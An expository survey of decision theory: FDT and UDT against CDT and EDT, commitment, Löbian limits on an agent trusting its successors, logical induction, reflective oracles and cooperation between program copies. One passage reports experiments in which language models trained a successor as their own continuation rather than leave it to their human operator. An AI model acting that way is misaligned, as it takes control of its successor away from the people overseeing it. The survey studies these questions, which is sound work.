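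MacAskill replies that what a parent should hope for depends on the world the daughter lives in. If the predictors are long dead and the parent can see into the boxes, the parent should hope that she takes both, like the well-informed friend in the prisoner's dilemma. If other people burn followers of FDT at the stake, the parent should hope she follows any other theory. Yudkowsky and Soares can dismiss the second example as unfair, because it punishes her for how she decides, but the first is an ordinary Newcomb problem. The parent who hopes she takes both boxes is, like her, considering the choice after the prediction has been made.

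### One person, many deciders

The conflict between the earlier and the later self is different if they are separate deciders. In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Hedden argues that when we judge whether someone is rational, her relation to herself at another time is not importantly different from her relation to another person. He bases this partly on cases in which it is unclear who is the same person as whom.

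DiGiovanni applies this view to the transparent boxes. The later self shares the earlier self's values and would be glad for both of them to have the million. But she is certain of what is in the boxes, so nothing she does can make the money more likely to be there. If the earlier self could have bound her, it should have done so, and she would then have nothing left to decide. If it only formed an intention, she is no more obliged to follow it than other people are to follow a social norm because someone has endorsed it.

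A supporter of UDT might answer that the later self is choosing a policy, and that leaving the $1,000 is the best policy even by her own standards. DiGiovanni objects that it is best only according to the probabilities she had before she looked, and that using those probabilities assumes updatelessness. The objection is fair, but someone who insists on judging the choice by present evidence alone also assumes the answer.

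Carlsmith has a more practical argument for paying the driver. In the desert, he would be willing to rig up a bomb that would blow off his arm in the city if he didn't pay, so he asks why he shouldn't skip the bomb and just pay. DiGiovanni replies with a story in which your mother, who values your survival as much as you do, finds you in the city with the driver. The driver is frail and harmless, and demands that your mother burn $5. Nobody would ask why she doesn't just burn it. An FDT agent would first want to know whether the driver rescued you because she predicted that your mother would burn the money. If so, the FDT agent would burn it, and if not, the story lacks the prediction that made the hitchhiker's payment worth considering.

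Treating each moment's self as a separate decider also seems to leave out much of ordinary life. A review of Hedden's *Reasons without Persons* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* gives the example of earning a degree, which requires choosing a subject and staying committed to it. DiGiovanni answers that in nearly all such cases, nothing relevant changes between forming an intention and acting on it. Someone who planned to go to the gym usually still has reasons to go. The transparent boxes are unusual because the later self has learned something that removes the reason for the plan.

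Ferrero (2010), in *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy & the Division of Deliberative Labor*, holds that a person who has made a decision about the future remains in rational control when the time comes, and that the decision has authority over what she does. It does not set off a mechanism that forces her to act. If Ferrero is right, DiGiovanni's choice between physically binding the later self and leaving her free is too narrow. But even if decisions generally have authority, a decision can lose it once its purpose is gone, and the person holding the glass of toxin knows that this has happened.

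Bermúdez (2010) attributes the problem to a clash of perspectives. Resolute choice looks compelling to someone assessing the whole sequence, but it couldn't guide an act from that perspective. For example, the hitchhiker in the city can admire the policy of paying and still wonder why she should pay now.

DiGiovanni accepts that it might be sensible to persuade oneself of updatelessness in advance. But people may overestimate how firmly their intentions bind them. Someone who wrongly thinks she has committed herself may give up the $1,000 without having gained the benefit of a real commitment. Others appeal to updatelessness in cases where there was no earlier self who could have wanted the commitment.

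### The best disposition and the best act

MacAskill thinks that FDT's defenders confuse the question of what kind of agent to be with the question of what to do. He compares this to chess. Checkmate determines who has won, but a player who thinks only about checkmate will play badly. She does better with rules of thumb, such as not bringing the queen out too early. Similarly, the standard that makes an act right may differ from the best procedure for choosing acts. He adds that the best procedure for a real person won't be CDT, EDT or FDT, because nobody's brain could do the calculations.

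He proposes that causal theorists use CDT to assess everything, including acts, characters and rules. They can then say that defecting is the right act in a prisoner's dilemma, but that if other people can tell what sort of person an agent is, she should be the sort who cooperates. They can also say that the hitchhiker should become someone who pays, even though paying is the wrong act.

Parfit had already argued that it can be rational to make oneself irrational. In his example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, a robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man expects the robber to kill them all even if he complies, to avoid being identified. He takes a drug that makes him briefly irrational, and he reels about the room asking the robber to kill his children because he loves them. Threats can no longer influence him, so the robber's best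 option is to leave before the police arrive. It was rational for the man to take the drug, but what he does under its influence is irrational, even though it saves his family.

On this view, the hitchhiker who pays is like the man on the drug. Yudkowsky and Soares find this unsatisfactory because they think the correct theory of rationality should endorse its own use. They note that some causal theorists, including Joyce, accept that rational agents can be inconsistent over time. The two sides therefore disagree about whether passing the self-replacement test is part of being rational, and more examples about money will not settle that.

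Schwarz makes much the same distinction in *On Functional Decision Theory*. Suppose someone can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 and will never be blackmailed again. According to FDT, she should refuse, because the blackmailer would probably have left her alone if she were someone who would refuse. Schwarz calls this insane, since she is already being blackmailed, but he admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

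Schwarz also doubts that FDT agents always do better. Among people facing a blackmailer, those who pay lose only $1. FDT looks better only if we also count how often different agents get blackmailed. Even then, Schwarz thinks it can do badly. In his example, a man is deciding whether to have children, who he knows would make him miserable. His father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. So FDT tells him to have children, and he has a worse life than a CDT agent in his position. A reader objected that if every ancestor reasoned this way, the story could never have started. Schwarz answered that the father's choice need only be likely to match the son's.

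Bomb presents the dispute more cleanly. MacAskill appeals to a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: an agent who is certain what each act will lead to should choose the act with the best result. Taking Left violates this principle. He thinks a similar principle would hold for near-certainty, which matters because one could object that nobody should be completely certain of anything.

Demski, replying to MacAskill, thinks that anyone who states a decision problem should be able to say how agents get into it, and that we should judge agents by how well they do across that whole process, rather than from the moment they see the bomb. In Bomb, agents who would take Left hardly ever face a bomb. MacAskill's own failure rate already describes this process, so Demski isn't adding it arbitrarily. But his argument doesn't give the unlucky agent who does face a bomb a reason to care how rarely that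 happens.

MacAskill also objects that judging acts by earlier probabilities would make people ignore what they learn. If he used to think he preferred avocado sandwiches but has since tasted both and prefers hummus, he should obviously choose hummus. Demski points out that an agent following UDT would also choose hummus, because the policy that looked best beforehand was to eat whichever sandwich it turned out to prefer.

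In August 2025, *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* defended FDT by stressing that the prediction in Newcomblike problems depends on the agent's own decision procedure. That is a reason to take one box when the contents are unknown. But MacAskill could agree that the prediction in Bomb depends on the agent's procedure and still deny that this matters to someone who can see the bomb.

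### Ahmed's sequence of bets

Causal theorists often defend taking both boxes on the principle that you shouldn't choose an act if you know that some particular alternative would leave you better off. Ahmed argues that whatever supports this principle also supports a second one, that you shouldn't make a series of choices if you know that some other series would leave you better off. He then describes a case in which CDT breaks the second principle. Schwarz sets out the case in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*.

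The agent faces a Newcomb problem in which the transparent box is empty and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expected her to take only that one. After choosing, but before seeing what is inside, she must bet on the prediction. If she bets that it was accurate, she wins $25 if she is right and loses $75 if she is wrong. If she bets that it was mistaken, she wins $75 if she is right and loses $25 if she is wrong. Her total winnings are:

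| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| **One box, bet on accuracy** | $125 | −$75 |
| **One box, bet on a mistake** | $75 | $75 |
| **Both boxes, bet on accuracy** | $25 | $25 |
| **Both boxes, bet on a mistake** | $175 | −$25 |

When the time comes to bet, she trusts the predictor, so she bets that the prediction was accurate. Knowing this in advance, she can reasonably take one box if she thinks the predictor expected that, or both if she thinks it expected both. Either way, she ends up in the first or third row. But whatever the prediction was, the fourth row pays $50 more than the first, and the second pays $50 more than the third. Ahmed concludes that causal theorists who accept this have no grounds for insisting on the principle for single choices.

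Schwarz replies that an agent controls only the choice in front of her, and should treat her future acts like someone else's. Two players who defect against each other would both have done better if both had cooperated, but this doesn't show that either chose badly, because neither could bring about mutual cooperation alone. The principle for single choices is about making the most of one's situation, whereas applying the principle for sequences means criticising an agent for failing to do something she was never in a position to do.

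This is close to Hedden's view, and it has an odd consequence that Schwarz describes in *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*. Suppose the agent can also toss a coin to decide how many boxes to take, and the predictor can foresee everything except the result of the toss. If she had to choose her boxes and her bet together, she couldn't settle on taking one box and betting on accuracy, because once she expected to do that, she would see that taking both boxes and betting on a mistake would bring her $175. The only plan she can settle on is to toss the coin and bet on a mistake, which is worth $75 on average. If she chooses the boxes first and the bet later, she can settle on one box and then bet on accuracy, for $125. So on the version of CDT that Schwarz prefers, being able to bind her later self would cost her $50.

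In a comment on that post, Gallow described a case in which choosing step by step costs the agent money. She picks one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next in the cycle (A to B, B to C or C to A). A reliable predictor has put nothing in the box it predicted she would end up with, $100 in the one after it and a bill for $100 in the one before it.

Suppose she picks A and thinks she will keep it with probability x. By a causal calculation, keeping A is worth 100x − 100 to her and swapping it for B is worth 100x − 60. Swapping is better by $40 whatever x is, so she pays $60 for an empty box she could have picked for nothing. The same happens if she starts with B or C. Schwarz wasn't sure the example met the conditions of his principles, but he found it worrying. His point about control explains why the agent can't avoid the loss by planning, but it doesn't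 make her second choice seem more reasonable.

### Is FDT a theory of commitment?

On 8 July 2026, nine days after Bentham's Bulldog's critique appeared, a writer on LessWrong proposed a truce in which FDT and UDT would become theories of commitment instead of rational choice. Decision theory would cover which act is rational now, and commitment theory would cover what an agent should commit to in advance. The writer said that everyone should commit as soon as possible to doing whatever it would have been good to have committed to. A person who had made this commitment would pay the driver, and even take Left in Bomb, out of something like loyalty to her past self, while admitting that the act was irrational.

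This resolves much of the dispute over the word "rational". MacAskill had already written that FDT "is not playing the same game as CDT or EDT", and Parfit's example of the man who takes a drug shows that a causal theorist can recommend becoming someone who acts irrationally. If a person can really bind herself before anyone predicts her behavior, both sides can agree that she should do so, and that she would later gain by escaping the commitment if she could.

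Causal theorists and FDT agents still disagree about what the commitment should cover. A causal theorist would include only predictions that nobody has made yet, as the CDT agent did when it rewrote itself, whereas an FDT agent would include earlier ones too. So it isn't a tautology that everyone should make the general commitment, because the two theories differ on what it would have been good to commit to. The proposal's author replies that nobody has predicted people accurately enough before they commit for this to matter. That may be true of people, but the reply hardly applies to a program whose code someone already has.

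The commitment also has to bind her later self. If a person can bind herself merely by resolving to take Left, her later self has no decision to make, and nobody needs to defend taking Left as a choice. If she can't, she can still choose Right when she faces the bomb, and calling FDT a theory of commitment doesn't settle whether she should.

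## Can a reasoner trust a successor that reasons the same way?

An agent that keeps its decision theory relies on reasoning it hasn't done yet to make its later choices. The proof that a UDT agent would never replace its theory leaves this out, because it assumes that the agent compares every possible policy at the start. An agent with realistic computing power has to work out many of its choices as they arise, so when deciding whether to keep its theory, it can only ask whether its later reasoning will be good enough.

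An agent that builds a successor is in the same position. Someone who writes a chess program that plays better than she does can't predict all its moves, because if she could, she would play as well as it does. Her confidence has to come from what she knows about how it chooses. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff made this a requirement for any theory of self-trust and called it the Vingean principle, as Demski, Hsia and Rapoport explain in *Understanding Trust*. In this field, a property of an agent "tiles" if agents that have it don't want to remove it from their later selves or successors, so that it repeats like a tile across a floor.

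### Acting only on proof

In a 2013 draft, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied agents that act only on what they can prove. Suppose such an agent controls the gates of a dam. It opens a gate only if a formal system T, such as Peano arithmetic with a coded description of the dam, proves that opening it is safe. The agent is thinking of handing over to a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same system. It reasons as follows:

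1. If the successor opens a gate, then T proves that opening it is safe.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. So if the successor opens a gate, opening it is safe.

The agent can check line 1 by reading the successor's code, but it can't prove line 2. By Löb's theorem, T proves "if T proves that this opening is safe, then it is safe" only if T already proves that the opening is safe. The agent can therefore approve the successor only for openings that T can prove safe in advance, which defeats the purpose of leaving the decisions to the successor.

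The agent can act today without line 2 because it has each proof in front of it, but it needs line 2 to rely on proofs it hasn't seen, including those it will find tomorrow. So it can't approve its own later self on these grounds either. Adding line 2 to T as an axiom would be worse, because T would then prove every statement, including "0 = 1" and the safety of every gate.

An agent can trust a successor that uses a weaker formal system than its own. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic (PA), let T₁ be PA plus the axioms that whatever T₀ proves is true, and so on. An agent that uses T₃ can approve a successor that uses T₂, but that successor can only approve one that uses T₁ or T₀.

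| Agent | System it uses | Successors it can approve |
|---|---|---|
| **First** | T₃ | those using T₂, T₁ or T₀ |
| **Second** | T₂ | those using T₁ or T₀ |
| **Third** | T₁ | those using T₀ |
| **Fourth** | T₀ | none |

Starting from T₁₀₀ allows a hundred replacements instead of three, but the sequence still ends. The agents also lose useful knowledge. The third agent can prove that PA is consistent, and therefore that FairBot defects against DefectBot, but the fourth can prove neither, so it could no longer run PrudentBot's test.

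### Why the same theorem helps FairBot

Löb's theorem also explains why two FairBots cooperate, which is compatible with its role here. Let φ be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If φ has a proof, it is true, because the programs search for such proofs and cooperate when they find one. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) calls a statement like this "potentially self-fulfilling". PA can prove from the programs' code that a proof of φ would make φ true, without assuming that its own proofs are reliable in general.

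The successor's code guarantees only that the gate will open if there is a proof that it is safe. To conclude from this that the gate is safe, the reasoner must also trust that whatever T proves is true.

In both cases, by Löb's theorem, anyone who can prove that φ is true if it is provable can also prove φ. The FairBots' programmers can easily prove that conditional, so they can also prove that the bots cooperate. The dam's agent wants to prove the conditional for openings that nobody has examined, but it can do so only if φ is also provable for those openings.

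FairBot illustrates both effects. PA proves that FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself, but Levine (2026) notes in *Math for AI safety* that the guarantee that nobody can exploit FairBot assumes PA proves nothing false about the programs. A mathematician can assume this from outside the system, but an agent that acts only on PA's proofs can't, so it could predict that two FairBots would cooperate and still be unable to certify FairBot as safe to use.

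### Weaker forms of trust

The same obstacle arises for ordinary belief as for proofs in arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) traces it to three common assumptions about an ideal believer: she believes whatever follows from her beliefs, believes that she has those beliefs, and believes everything her logic proves. If she can also form sentences about her own beliefs, Löb's theorem applies to her, and believing "whatever I believe is true" leads to a contradiction. The standard logics of knowledge and belief in game theory and philosophy all have this problem. Two weaker logics avoid it, but an agent who uses them gives up some self-knowledge.

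Another approach is to claim less for a successor's proofs. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), a reply to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, uses a notion of "assertible" that is weaker than "true". A system can affirm that everything it proves is assertible without adopting the general law that everything assertible is true. This is enough to trust someone else's judgement that a particular act is permitted, but giving a successor general permission to act is harder. One way to avoid this problem is to let the successor think but not act, perhaps by limiting which parts of the code it may rewrite. According to the paper, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had also constructed two infinite lines of agents in which each agent can justify starting the next and none falls below a chosen level of deductive power. The obvious design therefore naturally leads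 to a chain of weakening systems, but clever designs can avoid it.

Agents could also reason from arguments that fall short of proof. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) discusses a "heuristic estimator", which revises its estimate of a quantity as it receives new arguments. If it learns that a good argument exists for a high estimate, it could raise its estimate without seeing that argument. Löb's theorem doesn't seem to rule this out, because later arguments can reverse the change. For example, the standard axioms of set theory prove that each finite selection of those axioms is provably consistent. This can't prove that all the axioms are consistent together, but an estimator could treat it as evidence that they are. It is still a conjecture that an estimator can trust itself in this way.

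### Probabilities about one's own probabilities

Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. The theorem's proof combines other proofs with no loss of certainty. But someone who is 99% sure that A implies B and 99% sure of A may be only 98% sure of B, so a long argument can give little support to its conclusion.

Assigning probabilities to sentences also leads to a paradox, as with the sentence "my probability for this sentence is below 1/2". If an agent knows that its probability for this sentence is below 1/2, it should be certain that the sentence is true, and if it knows that its probability is 1/2 or more, it should be certain that the sentence is false. In 2013, Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Barasz avoided the paradox by letting the agent know its own probabilities only approximately. The agent can give the sentence a probability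 of exactly 1/2 and be sure that this probability lies between 0.499 and 0.501, or within any narrower range around 1/2, but it can't be sure whether the probability is below 1/2. The four proved that a consistent assignment of this kind exists, but no practical computer could produce it.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that a computer could run in principle. It treats the probability of a mathematical statement as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. Each day, a slow process proves more theorems and the prices change. The prices form a logical inductor if no trader with a reasonably fast strategy and limited risk can make unlimited profits from them. If the digits of π look random to every fast strategy, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" must approach 10 cents as n grows, because otherwise a trader could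 keep making money by betting on digits.

Logical inductors come to trust their own later beliefs. Their current probability for a statement approaches the average they expect their later probability to have. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains that this property isn't enough for trust. A reasoner might give a statement 50% and expect to be certain of the wrong answer tomorrow. The average she expects for tomorrow's probability is still 50%. Logical inductors also have a stronger property that rules this out. Roughly, an inductor's current probability for a statement, conditional on its later probability being at least p, is about p or more. The condition refers to the later probability with limited precision, which avoids the paradox.

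This is close to what the dam's agent wanted, since the inductor can rely on conclusions it hasn't reached yet. But the guarantees hold only in the long run, and the inductor may approach them very slowly. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "ultimately impractical". It also doesn't cover how to choose actions, so it isn't yet a theory of when an agent should let its later self decide.

### Reflective oracles

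An agent that reasons about similar agents faces a related difficulty. Suppose two programs each choose heads or tails, and the first wins if they match while the second wins if they don't. If each could work out the other's choice from its code, the first would copy the second and the second would do the opposite of the first, which is impossible.

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) avoids this with an imaginary device, called an oracle, that can answer at random. A program can ask the oracle whether the probability that some program outputs 1 is greater than a number p. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If the two are equal, it may give either answer, with any probability. The program being asked about may consult the same oracle, and a program can even ask about itself. For example, suppose a program asks whether it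 will output 1 with a probability above 1/2, then outputs 1 if the answer is no and 0 if the answer is yes. The oracle has to say yes half the time, so the program outputs 1 half the time and both answers are permitted.

Fallenstein and colleagues use a fixed-point theorem to prove that some oracle meets these conditions for all programs at once. Any proposed set of answers determines how the programs behave, and that behavior determines which answers are permitted. The theorem guarantees that at least one set of answers is among those it permits.

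A CDT agent can use the oracle to choose between two acts, 0 and 1, with a single question. It scales its utilities to lie between 0 and 1 and describes a program that outputs 1 with probability

(u(1) − u(0) + 1) / 2

where u(0) and u(1) are the utilities the acts would cause on average. It then asks whether this probability is above 1/2, and performs act 1 if the answer is yes. If act 0 brings $20 and act 1 brings $15, the utilities might be 1 and 0.75. The probability is then 0.375, so the agent takes the $20.

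If several agents choose this way, they play a Nash equilibrium, and for every Nash equilibrium of a game there is a reflective oracle that leads the agents to play it. Classical game theory therefore doesn't have to treat players as special objects outside the world. But the result doesn't make causal agents cooperate. In the twin prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs divided by 3, defecting is better by 1/3 whatever the copy does. If act 1 is defecting, the probability comes to 2/3, so each twin defects even though it can predict the other perfectly. Meulemans and colleagues proved that a similar oracle exists for their embedded agents, which can cooperate.

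None of this provides a computable agent. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) notes that a program can approximate some reflective oracles by revising its answers forever, though it can never confirm that an answer is final. Others can't be approximated even this way. All the players also have to share one oracle, which is hard to justify. In the stag hunt, for example, one oracle leads both hunters to hunt stag and another leads both to hunt hare, so assuming they share an oracle assumes their coordination problem is already solved.

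Demski also objects, in the post *seeking collaborators*, that reflective oracles let an agent foresee what any other program will do. This foresight makes trust easy, but the Vingean principle requires trust without it.

### Checking a successor by test

An agent might test its successor instead of trying to understand the successor's reasoning. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove that no test that always finishes can correctly judge every possible program. Suppose a program scores 1 for outputting 1 and 0 for anything else, and the current program outputs 0. Someone proposes a replacement that runs the test on itself, then outputs 0 if the test approves it and 1 if the test rejects it. If the test approves the replacement, it has accepted a program that is no better, and if it rejects the replacement, it has turned down a real improvement. Randomising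 the test doesn't help, because a randomised test that was wrong at most a third of the time could be converted into a perfect one by simulating all its possible coin tosses.

A test that rejects every successor never approves a bad one, so the theorem allows safe tests that reject some improvements. The proof-based agent at the dam has such a test, and the successors it wrongly rejects include its own equals.

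Perfect tests are possible if they measure only what a program does within a fixed time and the number of candidates is fixed. But Moser and colleagues construct a series of replacements in which the measured score rises each time while the true score falls. For instance, each new version might gain one point within the time limit and lose two after it. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar compromise by replacing exact verification with approximate trust in a successor over a limited period.

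Existing AI systems may favour similar successors without any such check. In experiments reported in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026), base models trained a successor as their own continuation 4% of the time and otherwise left it to their human operator. Models whose idea of themselves included others of the same family, others with the same goals, or others with the same preferences trained it as their continuation 48%, 44% and 43% of the time, respectively. This is evidence that these models prefer successors like themselves, but it doesn't show that they have good reason to trust those successors.

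### Trusting a choice not yet made

The main recent results concern agents that maximise expected utility instead of looking for proofs. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport prove that an agent using Dai's first version of UDT, which chooses each act separately, never strictly prefers to modify itself. The agent knows its later acts will follow the same rule but doesn't know what they will be, so the theorem fits the Vingean principle better than the proof for whole policies.

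The theorem needs several assumptions. Each modification can change only one of the agent's responses, payoffs can't depend on whether the agent modified itself or acted the same way without modification, and its separate choices must be compatible. The theorem also assumes "faith in joint argmax". Suppose the agent will choose tomorrow between a job worth 8 and a job worth 5. If it thinks it might choose badly, it may value "whatever I choose tomorrow" at only 7. It would then gain 1 by rewriting itself today to take the job worth 8. The assumption rules this out by requiring the agent to value its future choice at 8 or more, even if it doesn't yet know which job is better. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and admit that the assumption almost violates the Vingean principle.

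*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a follow-up, weakens this assumption. If the agent undervalues its future choice by at most ε, it never prefers a modification by more than ε. In the job example, the agent undervalues its future choice by 1 and prefers the modification by 1. For a suitable learning agent, the average error shrinks towards zero over time. One version of the result requires the agent to keep trying every combination of acts, though less and less often. The agent can learn what an irreversible modification is worth without risking it, because it can perform the same acts without modifying itself.

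A small average error can still include serious mistakes. An agent that undervalues its future choice by 1 on days 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on makes that mistake on only 100 of the first 10,000 days, so its average error is 0.01. But it might rewrite itself on one of those days, and the change might be permanent. The follow-up also assumes that the successor uses the same logical inductor, and does not settle what happens if the successor has its own.

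Combining logical induction with UDT is harder still. A UDT agent follows the plan that looked best at the start, but a logical inductor's first beliefs can be almost anything, because it has done little computation. Demski and colleagues illustrate their goal with a counterfactual mugging in which the coin may be biased and the agent sees some practice tosses. The predictor asks for $10 on heads and pays $100 on tails to an agent who would have paid on heads. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after those particular practice tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the bias, and pay unless the chance of heads is above 10/11. If the predictor averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them. Demski and colleagues want an agent to treat its own calculations the same way, learning from them unless it has a reason not to.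 They don't yet know how to do this, partly because it is unclear what counts as an observation when an agent has only thought for longer.

Demski has lost interest in the approach based on Löb's theorem, because probabilistic results look strong enough and have "much less suspicious-looking solutions", but still expects similar reasoning, perhaps using Payor's lemma, to matter for cooperation. According to *Abram Demski*, a profile on the website of the research training programme MATS, Demski has also made the search for a perfect decision theory a lower priority. In the new project, Demski sets updatelessness aside and studies when one logical inductor should trust another, with one representing human scientific and philosophical progress and the other representing progress in AI. The existing self-trust theorem doesn't settle this, because it concerns an inductor's trust in its own later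 beliefs, and a second inductor may have started from quite different beliefs.

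## Do the two ideals conflict?

Each ideal can exist without the other. The rule a CDT agent would adopt for itself is reflectively consistent, but a comment on *Can you control the past* points out that an agent following it still ignores correlations from before it adopted the rule, and so defects against older copies. EDT agents cooperate with their copies but aren't reflectively consistent, because they would rewrite themselves to refuse to pay when they receive the termite letter. An agent with both properties would have to understand its own reasoning well enough to approve of it, and settle its policies early enough that it never wanted different ones. Either requirement could interfere with cooperation.

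### Knowing what one will do

Under EDT, a player should cooperate because cooperating would be good news about the other player. But nobody gets news from something she already knows. Some philosophers have used this fact to defend EDT against the smoking lesion problem.

Imagine that a player in Newcomb's problem feels a tickle in her little finger whenever the million is in box B. Once she has checked her finger, her choice tells her nothing more about the box, so even an evidential reasoner would take both boxes. The philosopher Ellery Eells argued that a rational person always has something as good as a tickle, namely knowledge of her own beliefs and desires. The lesion can make her smoke only by making her want to. If T is a full description of what she believes and wants, then

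P(smoke | lesion, T) = P(smoke | no lesion, T)

and it follows that

P(lesion | smoke, T) = P(lesion | T)

In the smoking lesion problem, a woman who craves a cigarette can already infer from the craving how likely she is to have the lesion. Lighting the cigarette adds no evidence, so EDT permits her to smoke, an argument known as the tickle defence.

The trouble is that the same argument applies to Newcomb's problem. The predictor also has to go by what the agent believes and wants, so Eells concluded that a self-aware evidential reasoner takes both boxes. Richard Jeffrey, who developed EDT, had a similar thought about the prisoner's dilemma. In a passage that Huttegger quotes, he says that a prisoner who knows his own decision knows "nearly as much" about the other prisoner's choice as he will after acting.

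For example, suppose two players are sure to reach the same decision, but each has a 1% chance of pressing the wrong button. A player who thinks both decisions equally likely sees a gap p − q of about 0.96, so cooperating looks better. Once she knows that she has decided to cooperate, the other player will cooperate 99% of the time whichever button she presses, so the gap is zero and defecting is better by 1. But if she switches to defecting, so does the other player, and each averages about 1.01 instead of 1.99. A player who foresaw this would want to rewrite herself to stop deliberating once she had decided to cooperate, so she isn't reflectively consistent.

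Deliberation runs differently in a model by the philosopher Brian Skyrms. His agent leans more and more towards whichever choice currently looks better, and her act gives her less evidence as she becomes surer of it. If she leans towards taking one box, the gap shrinks until it reaches 0.001, where the evidential advantage of one box equals the extra $1,000. She stops there, almost certain to take one box but never quite decided. Huttegger replies that she has no reason to stop thinking just because two choices look equally good. If she keeps learning about herself, the gap keeps shrinking and she takes both boxes. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same process would turn a cooperator into a defector once the gap fell below 1/2.

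Huttegger accepts that introspection can fail to do this, for instance when an agent believes the predictor knows facts about her decision-making that she can't discover herself. Lewis thought such cases mattered, because a decision theory should also advise people who don't fully know their own minds.

EDT and CDT can still disagree when the agent has good self-knowledge. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, applies Huttegger's model to a story in which Death, a reliable predictor, will come for Tereza tomorrow in the city where he expects her to be. She can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, which carries a small penalty. EDT recommends staying, since Death will probably find her anyway and she may as well avoid the penalty. A causal reasoner can't settle, because as soon as she leans towards one city, the other looks safer. If she can randomise, she flees with a probability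 a little below one half. Khan shows that where the evidential reasoner ends up depends on exactly how the correlation fades as she deliberates, so reconciling EDT with CDT needs further assumptions.

The tickle defence is weakest when the players are exact, deterministic copies. Chance can't make such copies act differently, so learning about her own beliefs and desires can't make a player's act independent of her copy's, unless what she learns already settles what she will do. But an agent that is certain of its own act has another problem.

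### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that wants only money can take either a $5 note or a $10 note. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses this choice to show how self-knowledge can make a reasonable-looking program fail. If the agent is certain that it won't take the $10, the probability of any outcome given that it does is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined, so EDT has no value for taking the $10 to compare with the value of taking the $5.

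A program that reasons by proof doesn't divide by zero, but it can make a worse mistake. Suppose it looks for a proof that "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y", for some x greater than y. If it finds one, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. It seems bound to take the $10. Let φ be the statement "if the program takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets nothing".

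1. If φ has a proof, the program finds it and takes the $5.
2. It then gets $5, so the first half of φ is true.
3. It does not take the $10, so the second half is true too, because ordinary logic counts an "if" statement as true whenever its first part is false.
4. PA can follow this reasoning, so PA ⊢ □φ → φ.
5. PA ⊢ φ, by Löb's theorem.

So if the program searches long enough, it finds a proof of φ and takes the $5. Finding the proof makes φ true, just as finding a proof of cooperation makes the FairBots cooperate, but here the result is bad. Demski and Garrabrant admit that they biased the example toward this result by making the program take the $5 after a successful search. A program that looked for any proof about both acts, shortest first, would take the $10 here. But in a world that is harder to predict, the shortest proof may be spurious.

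Some people suggest that a real agent is never quite certain what it will do, since its hardware might fail. This makes the probabilities well defined, but not sensible. An agent that always goes left might expect to go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, and so expect going right to end in disaster. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that learns it is about to take the best available act, concludes that something has gone wrong, and would pay a significant sum to have someone reset it.

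A better remedy is for the agent to try each act occasionally, at moments it can't foresee, and learn from what happens. This solves the five-and-ten problem if the choice comes up often enough, but it can ruin cooperation between copies. Suppose two copies normally cooperate, but each defects 1% of the time, using its own random numbers. When one defects, the other is almost certainly cooperating, so the defector averages 2.98. When it cooperates, it averages 1.98. Each copy learns that defecting scores higher, both switch, and each ends up with about 1. Demski and Garrabrant make the same point with a security guard whose employer can read the guard's code. The guard may go unpunished for a random theft that nobody could foresee, but the employer will never hire a guard whose policy is to steal.

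*A possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* has the agent evaluate each act by imagining a program in its place that always performs that act. Taking the $10 then obviously brings $10. But the agent defects against an opponent like PrudentBot, which defects against unconditional cooperators. When the agent imagines cooperating, it imagines being an unconditional cooperator, so it predicts that PrudentBot would defect. It therefore expects PrudentBot to defect whichever act it chooses, and defects itself. One commenter called the method basically CDT.

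In some simple designs, self-knowledge demonstrably conflicts with cooperation, and two natural repairs make cooperation harder. But nobody has shown that every design has this problem. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) sets a standard for learners with limited computing power, and the agents that meet it generally choose as EDT recommends when their surroundings predict them. People can also know what they will choose and still choose well. Someone who knows that she'll take the $10 may have an absurd idea of what taking the $5 would involve, such as having gone blind, but she still takes the $10.

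### A defector among cooperators

An agent that avoids these difficulties and cooperates with others like itself may still meet agents that only look like it. In Dai's example, a population of 90% UDT and 10% CDT agents plays one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, and no agent knows which theory its partner follows. The UDT agents cooperate and get an average payoff of 1.8, while the CDT agents defect and get 2.8, so a CDT agent has no reason to convert.

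The CDT agents' advantage depends on the secrecy. If everyone could see everyone else's theory, UDT agents would defect only against CDT agents. They would average 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9, and a CDT agent would get 1. If a UDT agent instead recognises a CDT partner with probability d, and never mistakes a UDT partner for one, UDT agents average 1.8 + 0.1d and CDT agents 2.8 − 1.8d. The CDT agents therefore lose their advantage once d is above about 53%.

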